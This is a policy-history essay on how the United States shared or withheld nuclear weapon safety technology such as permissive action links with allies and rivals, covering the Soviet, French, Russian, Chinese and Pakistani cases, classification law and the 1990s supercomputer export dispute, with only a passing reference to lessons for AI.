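# Sharing Nuclear Safety Technology Between Rival States, and What It Suggests for AI

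## Why a state would help its rival prevent a nuclear accident

Nuclear safety assistance is help that one government gives another to prevent an accidental or unauthorized disaster involving the other's nuclear weapons, reactors or materials. It can be equipment, training, conversations between scientists or newly declassified physics. Since 1958 the United States has given such help to Britain, France, the Soviet Union and later Russia. It also gave some help to China and Pakistan, but refused to give either country the permissive action link (PAL), a lock that keeps a nuclear weapon from arming until someone enters an authorized code.

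Alliance explains only part of that record. Britain and France were allies, and the United States helped them with more than safety. But American officials also let the Soviet Union have the idea of the PAL, though it was the enemy that most of the American arsenal existed to deter. The New York Times article *U.S. Secretly Aids Pakistan in Guarding Nuclear Arms* (Sanger and Broad, 2007) reports that after the attacks of September 2001 the Bush administration decided against sharing the device with Pakistan, which by 2007 was formally a "major non-NATO ally". The comparison is not quite fair, since Moscow got an idea and the debate over Pakistan was about hardware, but the difference is still odd. Policy analysts have recently begun to treat the PAL as a precedent for AI as well, for example in RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025).

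### How an accident could become a war

Four parts of a nuclear weapon matter for its safety. An electrical circuit arms the weapon and fires the detonators, the detonators set off conventional explosive, and the explosive starts a nuclear reaction in the fissile material, which is plutonium or highly enriched uranium. In a plane crash or a fire, the conventional explosive may burn or go off on its own and scatter plutonium. Other governments worry about a more serious accident, in which the weapon produces a nuclear explosion.

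No known accident has caused a nuclear explosion. Dozens of incidents involving warheads have happened in the United States alone, but many were minor. Aboard the frigate USS Luce, for example, a warhead came off its missile and fell about eight feet, and the only damage was a dent. Designers build warheads so that several things have to go wrong together to cause a nuclear explosion, and in most of the known incidents only one or two did. That is somewhat reassuring, but it also means that single safeguards fail fairly often, and each failure leaves fewer to prevent an explosion if something else goes wrong.

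If a warhead exploded by accident at a Russian air base during a crisis, officers in Moscow would know within minutes that a nuclear weapon had gone off on their soil, but they might need much longer to find out whose it was. If they wrongly blamed the United States and fired, the Americans would be responding to a real attack. An unauthorized launch, by a rogue officer or a crew that misread its orders, is worse in one respect, because a missile really is on its way and the target country cannot tell from its flight that the other government never ordered it.

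Strategists were writing about nuclear accidents and accidental war by 1960. In a RAND memorandum, *On the Risk of an Accidental or Unauthorized Nuclear Detonation*, Iklé (1958) proposed locks on the weapons and more sensors to keep a warhead from firing outside the conditions of real use. Two years later, the economist Thomas Schelling's *Meteors, Mischief, and War* examined how an accident, a false alarm or deliberate mischief could start a war. Air Force Magazine introduced the essay with a call for forces that "do not have to go off like a match in a fireworks factory".

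A state can protect its own nuclear forces with locks and sensors and still be in danger from an accident in its rival's arsenal. This is the basic reason to help, and it doesn't require goodwill. An American president who thinks the worst of the Russian government still has reason to want that government to keep control of its missiles.

The argument gives a reason why a state might want to help its rival, but it doesn't show that rivals can cooperate. McDonnell (2023), in *Working with the Adversary*, a study for the research organization CNA, examined three American attempts to cooperate with the Soviet Union on nuclear risk. Eisenhower's 1955 proposal that each side let the other photograph its territory from the air failed within weeks. A moratorium on nuclear tests held for nearly three years, then collapsed in 1961. An understanding about nuclear weapons in NATO, worked out between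 1964 and 1966, lasted and opened the way to the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. McDonnell concluded that such cooperation works best when neither side thinks it will lose ground to the other, when leaders look years ahead, and when cheating is hard to hide. He recommended looking for areas where neither rival gains disproportionately, and named nuclear safety and security agreements as good historical examples. But none of his three case studies involved a transfer of safety technology, so they don't test whether such help leaves the balance between rivals unchanged. That evidence has to come from cases where safety help was given.

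### Safety, security and the demand for "always" and "never"

Nuclear safety means preventing accidents, such as a weapon detonating when lightning strikes it or a reactor releasing radiation. Nuclear security means preventing deliberate acts such as theft, sabotage or unauthorized use of nuclear weapons and material, including by a lieutenant who wants to start a war.

Writers do not use these terms consistently. People who work on weapons mainly use "security" to mean preventing unauthorized use, while people who work on reactors and civil stocks mainly use it to mean preventing theft or sabotage. American military documents divide the subject differently again. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996), a chapter of a safety manual, uses a separate term, "use control", for measures that allow authorized use and prevent or delay any other. The department's *Nuclear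 Surety*, a chapter of a later handbook, defines weapon system safety to cover unauthorized actions as well as accidents. This inconsistency matters for the history because a statement that the United States gave a country "nuclear security" aid may refer to a fence around a laboratory or to a lock inside a warhead, which are very different kinds of help.

All these terms relate to one requirement in the Department of Defense handbook, that a weapon must always detonate on its target when the President has authorized it and must "never detonate in any other environment or for any other reason". In normal conditions, before the weapon has received its enabling and arming signals, the chance of a premature nuclear detonation must be no more than one in a billion over the weapon's lifetime. In an accident, before the enabling signals arrive, it must be no more than one in a million. Any nuclear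 release bigger than the explosion of four pounds of TNT counts as a detonation. For an arsenal of five thousand weapons, the limit for normal conditions allows a combined chance of about one in 200,000 over their lifetimes. These figures are design requirements, and nobody has run enough tests to measure rates that low.

Making sure a nuclear weapon never detonates without authorization can make it harder to ensure that it always works when ordered. A lock that prevents unauthorized use can also jam and prevent authorized use. The explosives least likely to go off in a crash are heavier and bulkier than ordinary ones, so they do not fit every weapon. Designers trade safety features against performance, and some American warheads lack some of the available safety features.

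A state benefits if its rival's weapons never go off by mistake, but it gains nothing if they always go off on command, and may well prefer that they didn't. The ideal help would therefore prevent accidents without making the weapons more reliable. The handbook gives some reason to hope that such help is possible, because it treats safety and reliability as separate matters. Safety engineers study how things fail, while reliability engineers study what has to work. But both work on the same circuit in the same warhead, so a rival who learns how to protect that circuit may also learn something about how to build it.

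### Three questions about any offer of help

Whether a given piece of help is wise depends on whether it improves the recipient's weapons, exposes either state's arsenal, or changes how the recipient deploys its weapons.

The British case is one extreme in how much the help improves the recipient's weapons. Under the 1958 agreement, which the International Panel on Fissile Materials compiled as *Cooperation on the Uses of Atomic Energy for Mutual Defense Purposes*, each country gives the other information about weapons when it judges this necessary to improve the recipient's "atomic weapon design, development or fabrication capability". The purpose was better weapons, and any safety knowledge was shared as part of that work. The British case therefore cannot show that safety help is separable from weapons help, because nobody was trying to separate them. At the other extreme, night-vision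 goggles for a guard do nothing to improve a warhead. The PAL lies somewhere between. Officials in the Clinton administration feared that it would improve Chinese warheads, according to Sanger and Broad. They also reported that one of the delicate points of the design is how to bury the lock deep inside the weapon, and it is hard to discuss that without discussing the weapon itself.

Sharing safety technology can expose both the giver and the recipient. The same officials worried that the PAL would give China insight into how American systems worked, which would bring it closer to defeating them. Pakistani officers suspected that American devices in their warheads might contain a secret "kill switch", and that the real aim of the aid program was to find out where the weapons were. They took the equipment and in many cases would not show the Americans how or where they used it. The giver wants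 to know that the help is working, but can find out only by looking at things the recipient has good reason to hide. McDonnell advised that inspection should go deep enough to catch cheating but stop before it turns into intelligence collection. Pakistan apparently would not accept even checks on where the helicopters went.

The question about deployment is the least obvious of the three, because the help can work as intended and still do harm. A state that does not trust its own safeguards may keep its warheads in storage, away from its missiles. If it receives good locks, it may feel able to put the warheads on the missiles and send them out on patrol. Each weapon would then be safer than if it had been deployed without the locks, but the arsenal as a whole might be more dangerous than when the warheads were in storage.

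Vertical proliferation is the growth of existing arsenals, or their deployment in riskier ways, and horizontal proliferation is the spread of nuclear weapons to new states. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz (1981), in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, used the terms more narrowly, to refer to the number of weapons and the number of countries that had them. He observed that the major powers had kept adding to their stocks, while the weapons had spread slowly, to seven countries in 35 years if one counts India and Israel. Well before that, late in the talks on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, negotiators came to fear that the growth and improvement of the superpowers' arsenals might lead to accidental or unauthorized nuclear war, according to lecture notes from Nuclear Policy 101 (2021). Safety help is supposed to reduce that danger, but some of the benefit is lost if it also encourages a state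 to deploy more weapons or keep them readier to fire.

### The cases

| Recipient | Years | What the United States shared | What it withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 1958 to the present | Weapon design information, non-nuclear weapon parts and nuclear material, with safety as one part of a much wider exchange | Complete weapons |
| France | From 1970–71 | Safety advice, help with the reliability of existing missiles, later hints about warheads | At first, help with new missiles; direct warhead design information |
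| Soviet Union | 1960s | The idea of the PAL | The design of the PAL |
| Russia | From the 1990s | Joint work on warhead safety and security | Warhead information that stayed classified |
| China | From the 1970s; refusal of PALs in the 1990s | Civil nuclear science, reactor safety, protection of material | PALs |
| Pakistan | From 2001 | Training, fencing, surveillance, helicopters, detection equipment | PALs |

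The evidence behind these rows is uneven. For Britain, it is a public treaty, which the Department of Energy's fact sheet *The U.S.-U.K. Mutual Defense Agreement* (2024) describes as the most comprehensive such agreement the United States has with any country. For France, the White House admitted in 1989 that the United States had shared some weapons information since 1972, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *U.S. Shared A-Secrets With France*. The declassified papers that Burr (2011) collected in *The French Bomb, with Secret U.S. Help* date the start to 1970–71. They come only from American archives, because French law keeps the French half of the correspondence closed.

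Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, traces U.S.-China civil nuclear cooperation to the political opening of the early 1970s. His *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (2026) describes China as a latecomer eager to learn. Little of that cooperation survives at the official level. According to NTI (2026), a nonprofit that works on nuclear risks, strategic competition has derailed government contacts on nuclear security. An unofficial dialogue among experts remains, and it met in July 2026 at a center outside Beijing that the two governments had opened together ten years earlier.

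The row for Pakistan has the weakest evidence. It rests largely on what American officials told Sanger and Broad, who put the program's cost at almost $100 million over six years. Their newspaper had known details of the program for more than three years but held the story back after the administration asked it to, a decision that the Columbia Journalism Review (2007) questioned.

Some of the people who had built the American arsenal thought the refusals were a mistake. Harold Agnew, another former director of Los Alamos, told Sanger and Broad that the lawyers' appeals to secrecy were nonsense. "Anybody who joins the club should be helped to get this," he said, naming India, Pakistan, China and Iran. He cared most that the people handling the weapons could not use them without authorization.

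Iran is an odd inclusion on that list, since it had no nuclear weapons in 2007. A standing promise to help any state that acquires them makes acquiring them a little safer and more respectable, which works against efforts to limit their spread. The Clinton administration faced this problem in 1998, when Pakistan had just tested its first weapons and Washington still hoped to persuade it to give them up. The Bush administration later dropped that hope, and the objection lost most of its force in Pakistan's case. The worries about improving a rival's warheads and revealing how American ones worked remained, and calling the secrecy nonsense does not address them.

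## Which safety devices can be described without describing the weapon

Separability is the degree to which one state can explain a safety technique, and another can adopt it, without conveying weapons capability or revealing an arsenal's weak points. It varies widely, mostly with how deep in the weapon the measure sits. An American engineer could advise a Russian colleague on fences without either learning anything about the other's warheads, but they could not get far in discussing why a warhead would survive a fire without talking about what is inside it.

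A safety technique can be easy to explain but hard to adopt. Anyone can advise a rival to use an explosive that won't go off in a crash, but the rival may have to redesign its warhead to follow the advice. Conversely, a buyer can run equipment without being told how it works. The physicist James Acton, in *On the Regulation of Dual-Use Nuclear Technology*, gives the example of uranium enrichment plants in the United States and France. They use centrifuges from the European consortium Urenco on "black box" terms, which keep the operators from learning classified details of the design. A warhead lock would be harder to supply that way, because someone has to connect it to the warhead's circuits.

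Two studies in the mid-1990s, one at Sandia National Laboratories and one at a NATO workshop, examined whether the five recognized nuclear powers should discuss weapon safety with each other. Jason Weaver reports in *One in a Million, Given the Accident* that both favored informal exchanges. He lists the risks that safer designs might make an adversary's weapons readier or more reliable, and that participants might accidentally reveal information unrelated to safety. These risks correspond closely to the three questions about any offer of help: whether it improves the recipient's weapons, exposes an arsenal or changes how the recipient deploys its weapons.

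The table lists the measures from most to least separable. The order is a judgment based on public descriptions, and some adjacent measures in the middle could reasonably go in either order.

| Measure | What it guards against | What it depends on | Main question it raises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fences and guards | Theft and sabotage | The site | Exposure of locations |
| Material accounting | Undetected theft of plutonium or enriched uranium | Measurements and records | Exposure of the size of the stock |
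| Two-person rule | A lone insider | Staff and procedures | Almost none |
| Sealed containers | Tampering, and damage in storage or transport | The outside of the weapon | Slight exposure |
| Early PALs | Use by anyone without the code | The arming circuit | Exposure, deployment |
| ESDs | Arming on the ground or in handling | The path of the missile or bomb | Exposure of the delivery system |
| Insensitive explosives | Explosion of the conventional charge in a crash or fire | The explosive system and whatever it drives | Improvement of the weapon |
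| Late PALs | Use without the code, including by people who tamper with the weapon | The layout inside the warhead | Exposure, improvement, deployment |
| Design-level safety | A nuclear explosion after the conventional charge goes off by accident | The nuclear design | Improvement of the weapon |

### Protection outside the warhead

Fences, guards and cameras protect a warhead store the same way they protect a bank. The supplier needs to know about the perimeter but not the weapons inside it. The recipient worries that the supplier will learn where the perimeter is, as Pakistan's officers suspected.

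Teaching material accounting conveys nothing about warheads, because the method is arithmetic. Acton explains that in an enrichment plant the uranium-235 going in has to equal the uranium-235 coming out in the product and the waste. Inspectors take inventories at intervals, check transfers, and treat a shortfall as a sign that someone has diverted material. Measurements are never exact and inspectors usually check only a sample, so they get statistical confidence rather than proof. Acton is writing about international inspectors, but a government can use the same method to find out whether its own staff are stealing material. The accounts themselves are more sensitive than the method, since they show roughly how much material a state has for making warheads.

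Under the two-person rule, nobody may be alone with a nuclear weapon, and each of the two people present must understand the task well enough to notice if the other does something wrong. A state can explain this rule to anyone, but the rule is only a procedure and does nothing in a plane crash. Weaver thinks early American planners relied too much on careful design and on crews following the rules. He mentions that crew members could bump the switch that armed a bomb, or play with it out of boredom.

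Sealed containers protect a weapon or its material in storage and transport, and the seal shows whether anyone has opened them. Their builder has to know the size and weight of the contents and how to hold them still, but not how they work. American officials seem to have taken this view by 1956, when they declassified the size and weight of shipping containers that revealed no nuclear or military information, according to the Department of Energy's *Restricted Data Declassification Decisions 1946 to the Present* (2002).

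In the early 1950s, American crews kept the nuclear material out of the bomb until shortly before use, a precaution about as separable from the weapon's design as a safety measure can be. There were more than 30 accidents and incidents between 1951 and 1960. Weaver writes that these early accidents posed no risk of a nuclear detonation because the weapons involved had removable cores. In the late 1950s, designers began sealing the nuclear material into the weapon at the factory, partly to make the weapon readier to fire. This also protected the people who handled it, but safety now depended on switches and sensors inside the weapon.

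### Locks and sensors on the weapon

The United States developed the first PALs, a type of weapon lock, because it was stationing nuclear weapons in allied countries. Papers at the National Security Archive show that officials wanted to prevent "an Ally Seizing a Weapon" or "a Psychotic Attempt to Fire One". President Kennedy halted the dispersal of weapons to NATO allies until plans to install PALs were under way.

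The Category A PAL of 1962 was a basic electromechanical switch with a single four-digit code. According to Sandia's *History of the Mk 49 Warhead*, officials asked Sandia on April 24, 1962, for a device to prevent unauthorized detonation of the warhead on the Jupiter missile. Sandia released a design with a coded switch on September 25, and the chronology lists the conversion of existing warheads four days later. Five months is too short to redesign a nuclear warhead, so the engineers must have worked with the one they had, which required them to understand its arming circuit but probably not much about its nuclear parts. A foreign engineer fitting a similar switch would be in the same position. Even so, a state that described its own switch in detail would reveal something to a rival about the path of its arming signals.

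An environmental sensing device (ESD) is meant to prevent accidents, whereas a PAL is meant to prevent unauthorized use. An ESD blocks arming until the weapon has sensed the conditions of a genuine launch or drop, usually with an accelerometer or barometer that closes a switch at the right acceleration or air pressure. A weapon on a truck or in a storeroom doesn't normally meet those conditions. The idea is easy to share, but the settings have to match the missile or bomb, so discussing them in detail would reveal how the missile flies. An ESD is less likely to make the recipient's weapons more reliable. When Sandia's engineers pushed for ESDs on missile warheads in the late 1950s, the Army objected that another switch would make the warheads less reliable.

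Environmental sensing devices (ESDs) are least useful when a bomb falls out of a damaged aircraft, because the bomb goes through much of what it would in an attack. On January 24, 1961, a B-52 broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and its two bombs came down separately, one with its parachute open. Parker Jones, a Sandia engineer, later wrote that the breakup and the fall had damaged or activated three of that bomb's four safety mechanisms. A single low-voltage switch, still set to "safe", kept the firing signal from the explosives.

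In the late 1960s a new safety department at Sandia began testing components in fires and other accident conditions, and found that wires, switches and circuit boards did not behave as their designers had assumed. The department's solution, Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety, encloses the critical parts in barriers that keep out stray electrical energy. A switch called a strong link lets arming signals through only after it receives a pattern that is extremely unlikely to arise by accident. A component called a weak link fails early in a fire, so that the weapon is inoperable before the barriers fail.

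Designers also try to make these protections independent of each other. If two of them each fail once in a thousand accidents, and their failures are unrelated, both will fail in one accident in a million (1/1,000 × 1/1,000). A third like them lowers the figure to one in a billion. Engineers can therefore support such numbers without running a million tests, although Weaver notes that independence is harder to achieve in more complicated weapons.

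Weaver describes all these principles in an unclassified paper that a rival can read. But an engineer applying them has to know what a particular warhead is made of and how heat moves through it to be sure that a weak link will fail before the barriers do. Almost every American weapon of the 1970s needed some alteration to meet the new standard, and in 1990 only half the stockpile had the system. Some of that delay came from cost and from reluctance in the Defense Department and the laboratories, so the contrast with the five months for Jupiter exaggerates the technical difference.

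### When the protection is part of the design

Describing insensitive explosives, which are less likely to go off in a crash or fire, gives away very little. But the explosive also has to start the nuclear reaction when the weapon is fired, so a designer who switches to an insensitive one has to make room for a bulkier charge and work out whether the weapon still performs. Without nuclear tests this is hard even for the United States, where refurbished warheads often have to reuse old nuclear material and other components. An American who helped a Russian laboratory make the change would be helping it redesign a warhead.

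Late PALs moved in the same direction. In a Category A weapon the lock was more or less an addition. The Category F PAL accepts only a limited number of wrong codes and resists tampering. The limit on tries is easy to explain, since bank cards do the same with PINs. Resistance to tampering depends on where the lock sits and what surrounds it, so explaining it would mean describing the inside of the warhead and the attacks that the designers expected. That would help a rival build its own lock, but also help it plan ways around American ones. A rival with better locks might also deploy its weapons more freely.

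Paul Robinson, then the director of Sandia, testified to Congress that the laboratory designed the systems for arming and firing American weapons as well as those for safety, reliability and use control. The American most qualified to help a rival with one of the later PALs would therefore very likely also know how the weapon fires.

### One-point safety

In a deliberate detonation, the conventional explosive goes off in a controlled way and drives the nuclear material into the state the designer intended. In a crash or fire, the detonation would probably start at a single point. A weapon is one-point safe if it produces practically no nuclear yield when that happens. In 1968 Carl Walske, the Pentagon's senior official for atomic energy, required every weapon in the stockpile to meet a numerical standard. If the explosive detonates from one point, the chance of a nuclear yield above the usual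 threshold, the equivalent of four pounds of TNT, must be less than one in a million.

Any government can adopt the standard, and it can be published without revealing anything about how to build a bomb. But showing that a warhead meets the standard is probably the hardest task in nuclear safety to describe without describing the weapon.

An electrical system can reach a one-in-a-million chance of failure by combining two independent protections that each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing. One-point safety depends on the explosive and the nuclear material together, so a designer can't reach the same odds by adding a second independent protection. The designer has to work out what the explosive would do to the nuclear material in an accident, and how far a nuclear reaction would get before the material flew apart. Predicting the yield of a weapon that goes off as intended requires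 answering the same questions from a different starting point. Both calculations need the exact shapes and materials in the warhead, and both need experiments to check the computer model. A code good enough to establish that a warhead won't produce a yield in an accident is therefore likely to be useful for predicting its yield when it is detonated as intended.

Official practice also connects safety to weapon design. The Department of Defense applies its numerical safety criteria while a weapon is being designed, to ensure one-point safety. The United States ran safety experiments in 1955, when it was still testing nuclear weapons. Under a test ban, it relies on old test data, non-nuclear experiments and computer simulation to keep confidence in its stockpile, according to *Nuclear Weapons* (1996), a statement by GAO, Congress's auditing agency, on Russia's request for American computers.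 A country that has run few nuclear tests has little data to check a simulation against, so it would need help with one-point safety more than Russia would. It would also learn more about weapon design from that help.

### The dispute over supercomputers for Russia

The United States faced a version of this problem in the 1990s. In the fall of 1995, two American manufacturers applied to sell high-performance computers to Russia's weapons laboratories at Arzamas-16 and Chelyabinsk-70. According to press reports, the stated purpose was to monitor pollution in groundwater and the atmosphere. The following summer, Viktor Mikhailov, Russia's minister of atomic energy, asked for a more powerful machine, the Convex SPP 2000, and said it would help maintain the nuclear stockpile.

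The United States was willing to work with Russia on warhead safety, within limits that Harold Johnson (1997) described in *Export Controls*, his testimony to a House subcommittee. Joint projects had to be unclassified and could not improve the performance of Russian weapons or contribute to their design. Los Alamos treated "performance" as essentially the same as reliability, so the policy assumed that officials could help with safety without improving reliability.

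A computer can be used on both sides of that distinction. Mikhailov wrote in September 1996 that the machine would be used to "confirm the reliability" of the arsenal, according to the Wisconsin Project's *U.S. Says “No” to Supercomputers for Russia’s Nuclear Weapon Labs*. The Department of Energy had already assured Congress that the cooperation excluded reliability testing. American rules let the government demand inspections of a buyer's programs, logs and output, or monitor a computer remotely. But it is hard to imagine a weapons laboratory letting foreign inspectors read the programs it uses to study its own warheads.

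The United States blocked the licenses, but Russia still got computers from Silicon Graphics and through a European distributor of IBM machines, apparently without export licenses. The Wisconsin Project's *Russia's Nuclear Labs Get U.S. Supercomputers* reports that in January 1997 Mikhailov said Russia would obey the test ban and design its warheads with simulated explosions. Johnson's testimony describes a narrower purpose, which was to keep existing weapons in working order. Russia also said that American negotiators had promised it access to supercomputers if it signed the test ban. The Clinton administration denied making that promise.

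IBM pleaded guilty in July 1998 and agreed to pay $8.67 million. The two governments later settled the rest of the matter by moving 16 IBM machines from the weapons laboratories at Arzamas-16, by then called Sarov, to a civilian computing center, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. HPCs to Be Moved to Russian Civilian Center*.

The dispute is good evidence that the tools for maintaining a warhead can also be used to design one. It is weaker evidence about one-point safety, which Johnson never mentioned in testimony. It also doesn't prove that safety cooperation needed the computers, since an official at one of the American laboratories told GAO that the joint work then under discussion could go ahead without exporting them. According to the Arms Control Association, the two governments agreed on three unclassified projects in February 1997, while the licenses were still blocked. The American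 limits left room to talk about safety but not to supply a general-purpose tool, because the United States had no practical way to confine the tool to safety work once it arrived.

### What American law keeps secret

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created the legal category of Restricted Data. It covered all data on the manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of fissionable material and the use of that material to generate power, except what officials had declassified. The 1954 version added the design of weapons and allowed officials to release information if publishing it would pose no undue risk to "the common defense and security". The definition makes no exception for safety, so a fact about a warhead's safety switch is secret by default, like a fact about its yield, until officials decide to release it.

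Officials have released many facts about weapon safety, usually with very little detail. In 1958 they declassified the term "one point detonation" in connection with the safety experiments of 1955. In 1972 they released the "mere fact" that some American weapons are inherently safe, and in 1973 the feature of a coded switch that limits the number of tries. They disclosed only in 1983 that designers use multidimensional computer codes, and that release did not include the codes themselves. In 1998 they decided that after an accident the government could disclose the maximum amounts of certain hazardous materials in a weapon. The Department of Energy cautions in its list that entries can look terse or incomplete, and many of them permit only a bare statement. In effect, the law often separates the existence of a safety technique from its details, which suits a state that wants to give a rival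 an idea but keep the engineering secret.

The details of locks are classified much more strictly. A Department of Energy order (2010) puts some use-control information into two specially restricted groups, Sigma 14 and Sigma 15, and requires a strict "need-to-know" for access. Information belongs in these groups if it could significantly help an adversary set off a weapon without authority or stop the United States from using one. It doesn't have to reveal anything about weapon design. A detail about a PAL may be useless to a bomb designer and still qualify because it would make American weapons vulnerable.

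Classification rules and the separability test agree that fences can be discussed openly and that the nuclear design can't. They often disagree about what lies in between, because classification combines two dangers that the separability test distinguishes. Information may be secret because it would improve a rival's weapons or because it would expose American ones, and an outsider can't tell which from the classification marking. If the reason is exposure, a state might still be able to help, for instance by designing a simpler lock that it doesn't use itself. That option is much less promising for one-point safety, because helping a rival achieve it largely means sharing design knowledge.

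Unclassified technology can also be dangerous to share. The computers Russia wanted were commercial products, and to the extent that they were kept out of the weapons laboratories, export-control law was the reason. Acton points out that civilian codes for modeling reactor cores or the movement of radiation may also be adaptable to weapon studies.

The law also treats some information differently depending on who will receive it. Officials can move facts that relate mainly to the military use of weapons into a category called Formerly Restricted Data. They then protect these facts like other national security secrets inside the United States, but not when the government wants to share them with a foreign country. A safety fact in this category can therefore be easier to share between American agencies than its place in the weapon would suggest, and harder to share with Moscow.

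## Sharing an idea but not a design: the Soviet Union and France

The United States has tried two ways of helping another nuclear state while telling it very little. In the early 1960s, Americans let the Soviet Union know that they were putting coded locks on nuclear weapons, but kept the engineering secret. In the 1970s, American and French officials worked out a method they called negative guidance, in which French experts would describe their designs and Americans would tell them which ones were mistakes. The locks were a safeguard from the start, whereas the French mainly wanted negative guidance for building warheads.

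### A lock for weapons in Europe

The PAL was first meant to solve a problem inside NATO. By 1960 the United States had placed nuclear weapons on allied bases, and some members of Congress worried about who could fire them. According to a hearing transcript at the National Security Archive, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy asked two consultants that year to look into a "permissive link". They were Harold Agnew, who later thought the secrecy around PALs was nonsense, and John Foster, a weapons scientist who would run much of the American help to France a decade later. A subcommittee then toured NATO installations and recommended electronic devices to the President.

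In May 1962 Jerome Wiesner, President Kennedy's science adviser, reviewed the available equipment in a memo attached to the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962). He listed four purposes a lock might serve, each technically harder to achieve than the last. His list helps show how much protection a rival could get from hearing only the idea. The last column of the table is this report's judgment, not Wiesner's.

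| Aim of the lock | Wiesner's view of the 1962 equipment | What a rival could do with the idea alone |
|---|---|---|
| Stop one deranged person | Probably decisive, on top of existing safeguards | Build a simple coded switch |
| Meet legal and political demands for American control | Outside his review | Very little, since these demands came from American law and NATO politics |
| Stop American or allied troops from firing without orders in a crisis or in combat | Would deter them | Build the switch and decide which headquarters keeps the codes |
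| Make a stolen or captured weapon useless | Not fully possible until a weapon could destroy itself when someone tampered with it | Very little, since this depends on the inside of the weapon |

The equipment was crude. Most of the bombs and longer-range missiles would get an electromechanical lock that opened with a preset number. Some bombs could not easily take one, so technicians would temporarily put a combination lock over the socket for the arming plug. The plugs would go into safes that could destroy their contents. Wiesner had nothing to offer for the Davy Crockett, a missile small enough to go to the front line.

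He gave Kennedy five programs to choose from. The smallest, at $2.9 million, covered the Jupiter missiles in Turkey and Italy and the bombs for allied aircraft on alert. On June 6, 1962, Kennedy chose the largest, which cost about $23 million and would take until August 1964. It covered every nuclear weapon the United States had sent or would send to NATO commands, including those held by American troops.

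That choice made the locks more relevant to Moscow, because every nuclear power has to control the weapons held by its own soldiers. The Soviet government had little reason to care how Washington restrained the Italian air force.

### How the idea reached Moscow

The idea appeared in a 1961 Saturday Evening Post article, before Kennedy gave his order. More deliberate disclosures followed. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, talked about the locks in a speech at Ann Arbor, Michigan. In 1963 the subject came up at a meeting in Chicago and at a Pugwash conference, one of a series where scientists from both blocs discussed arms control in private.

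The Cuban missile crisis took place between Kennedy's order and McNaughton's speech. The Soviet Union had put medium-range and tactical nuclear missiles in Cuba without consulting or informing its East European allies, according to *The "Lessons" of the Cuban Missile Crisis for Warsaw Pact Nuclear Operations* (Kramer 1995). On October 27, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American U-2 spy plane without permission from Moscow. They used a conventional missile, but officials in Washington could not know whether the Kremlin had ordered the attack. After the crisis, it was hard to treat an unauthorized Soviet launch as merely theoretical, and much easier to argue that American safety depended partly on how well Moscow controlled its own officers.

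Some officials objected to telling the Soviets, partly because they feared that Moscow would keep more weapons on alert if it trusted its own locks. Disclosure could also reveal a weakness in American forces. Wiesner had warned Kennedy that a locked weapon would not work if its number failed to arrive from headquarters, so a Soviet planner who knew about the locks could conclude that cutting communications might leave American weapons in Europe useless. But this risk was small. Wiesner also pointed out that the numbers could travel by any route that could carry an order to fire, and Soviet planners did not need the Michigan speech to know that such orders depended on communications.

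Schelling remarked that a 12-year-old could grasp the mechanics. He was right about the basic device, which is only a coded switch. Knowing this would not help anyone improve a warhead's yield or weight, or defeat an American lock. The difficult engineering begins with the last aim in the table, when a captor has the weapon in a workshop and plenty of time, and none of the public descriptions had to explain that engineering.

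A speech is also an easy way to help a rival, because it needs no treaty or inspectors, and the Soviet government didn't have to admit that it had a problem. Unlike a speech, a private meeting at a conference let a Soviet scientist ask an American whether the locks were real, and judge from the answer whether the whole thing was propaganda.

### Whether Soviet forces adopted the locks

The evidence that Soviet forces came to use such locks includes an article by General Vladimir Tolubko, a commander of the Soviet Strategic Rocket Forces, and the work of Stephen Meyer, an American political scientist who studied Soviet nuclear operations. Tolubko was in a position to know, but he had good reason to make his own forces sound well controlled. Meyer had no such motive, but he was studying a very secretive military from the outside.

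A Soviet general's reassurances are also ambiguous. A government can truthfully say that nobody can launch its missiles without authority if it has a lock on the launcher, a rule that two officers must turn keys, or a separate service guarding the warheads. A PAL is a lock on the weapon itself, so it keeps working even if someone carries the weapon away. The Soviets probably had technical locks of some kind, but it is much less certain how closely these resembled American ones or how many weapons had them.

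It is even harder to tell whether American disclosure was the cause. The idea was safe to share because it was simple, but for the same reason Soviet engineers could easily have thought of a coded switch themselves. Soviet leaders also had their own motive to keep control of their warheads. They would not tell even their allies about the missiles in Cuba, so they probably did not need Washington to suggest it. Even strong evidence that the locks existed cannot show where the idea came from. That would take something like a Soviet design paper or a memoir that mentions the American program.

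The disclosure could have helped even if the idea was not new in Moscow. An engineer who wanted money for a lock could have pointed out that the Americans were spending millions on theirs. A general who thought locks made weapons unreliable would have had to explain why the Americans disagreed. These effects are plausible, but nobody has demonstrated them. Disclosure was probably still a sensible bet, since the Americans gave away so little. But a country that only publishes an idea can't learn from that whether anyone used it, or used it well, for example by keeping the codes away from the weapons.

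### Safety talks with France

The United States later gave France the principle of the PAL as well, and in this case the results were much easier to see. As recently as 1964, the Johnson administration had formally ruled out help for the French nuclear force, and France had ended earlier talks on weapon safety in the same decade. President Nixon was more sympathetic. France raised safety again in 1970, and American officials were receptive partly because they expected to learn more about the French arsenal. Burr tells this story from the American archives in *U.S. Secret Assistance to the French Nuclear Program, 1969-1975*, an essay for the Wilson Center, a research institute.

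In March 1971 Nixon approved help with safety in one directive and help with missiles and computers in another. Safety was less contentious than missiles and computers, which caused a bitter argument inside the government. Guidance issued in November let American experts explain the principles of PALs but not their details. It barred them from sharing Restricted Data or Formerly Restricted Data, although Burr found a loophole that seems to have allowed them to share some Formerly Restricted Data. A congressional committee had to agree first, and the talks did not begin until June 1972.

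The exchanges with France went reasonably well. A status report by the State Department official Ronald Spiers (1973), *Memorandum from Ronald I Spiers to the Deputy Secretary of Defense*, said that French safety practice had impressed an American team. In March 1974 John Walsh, in *Memorandum From the Deputy Director of the Office of Strategic and Space*, told the Secretary of Defense that French safety designs were adequate and that the Americans had little left to learn. The French believed that the exchanges had improved their designs. They wanted more detailed exchanges that also covered subjects such as training and keeping the two countries' missile submarines from interfering with each other.

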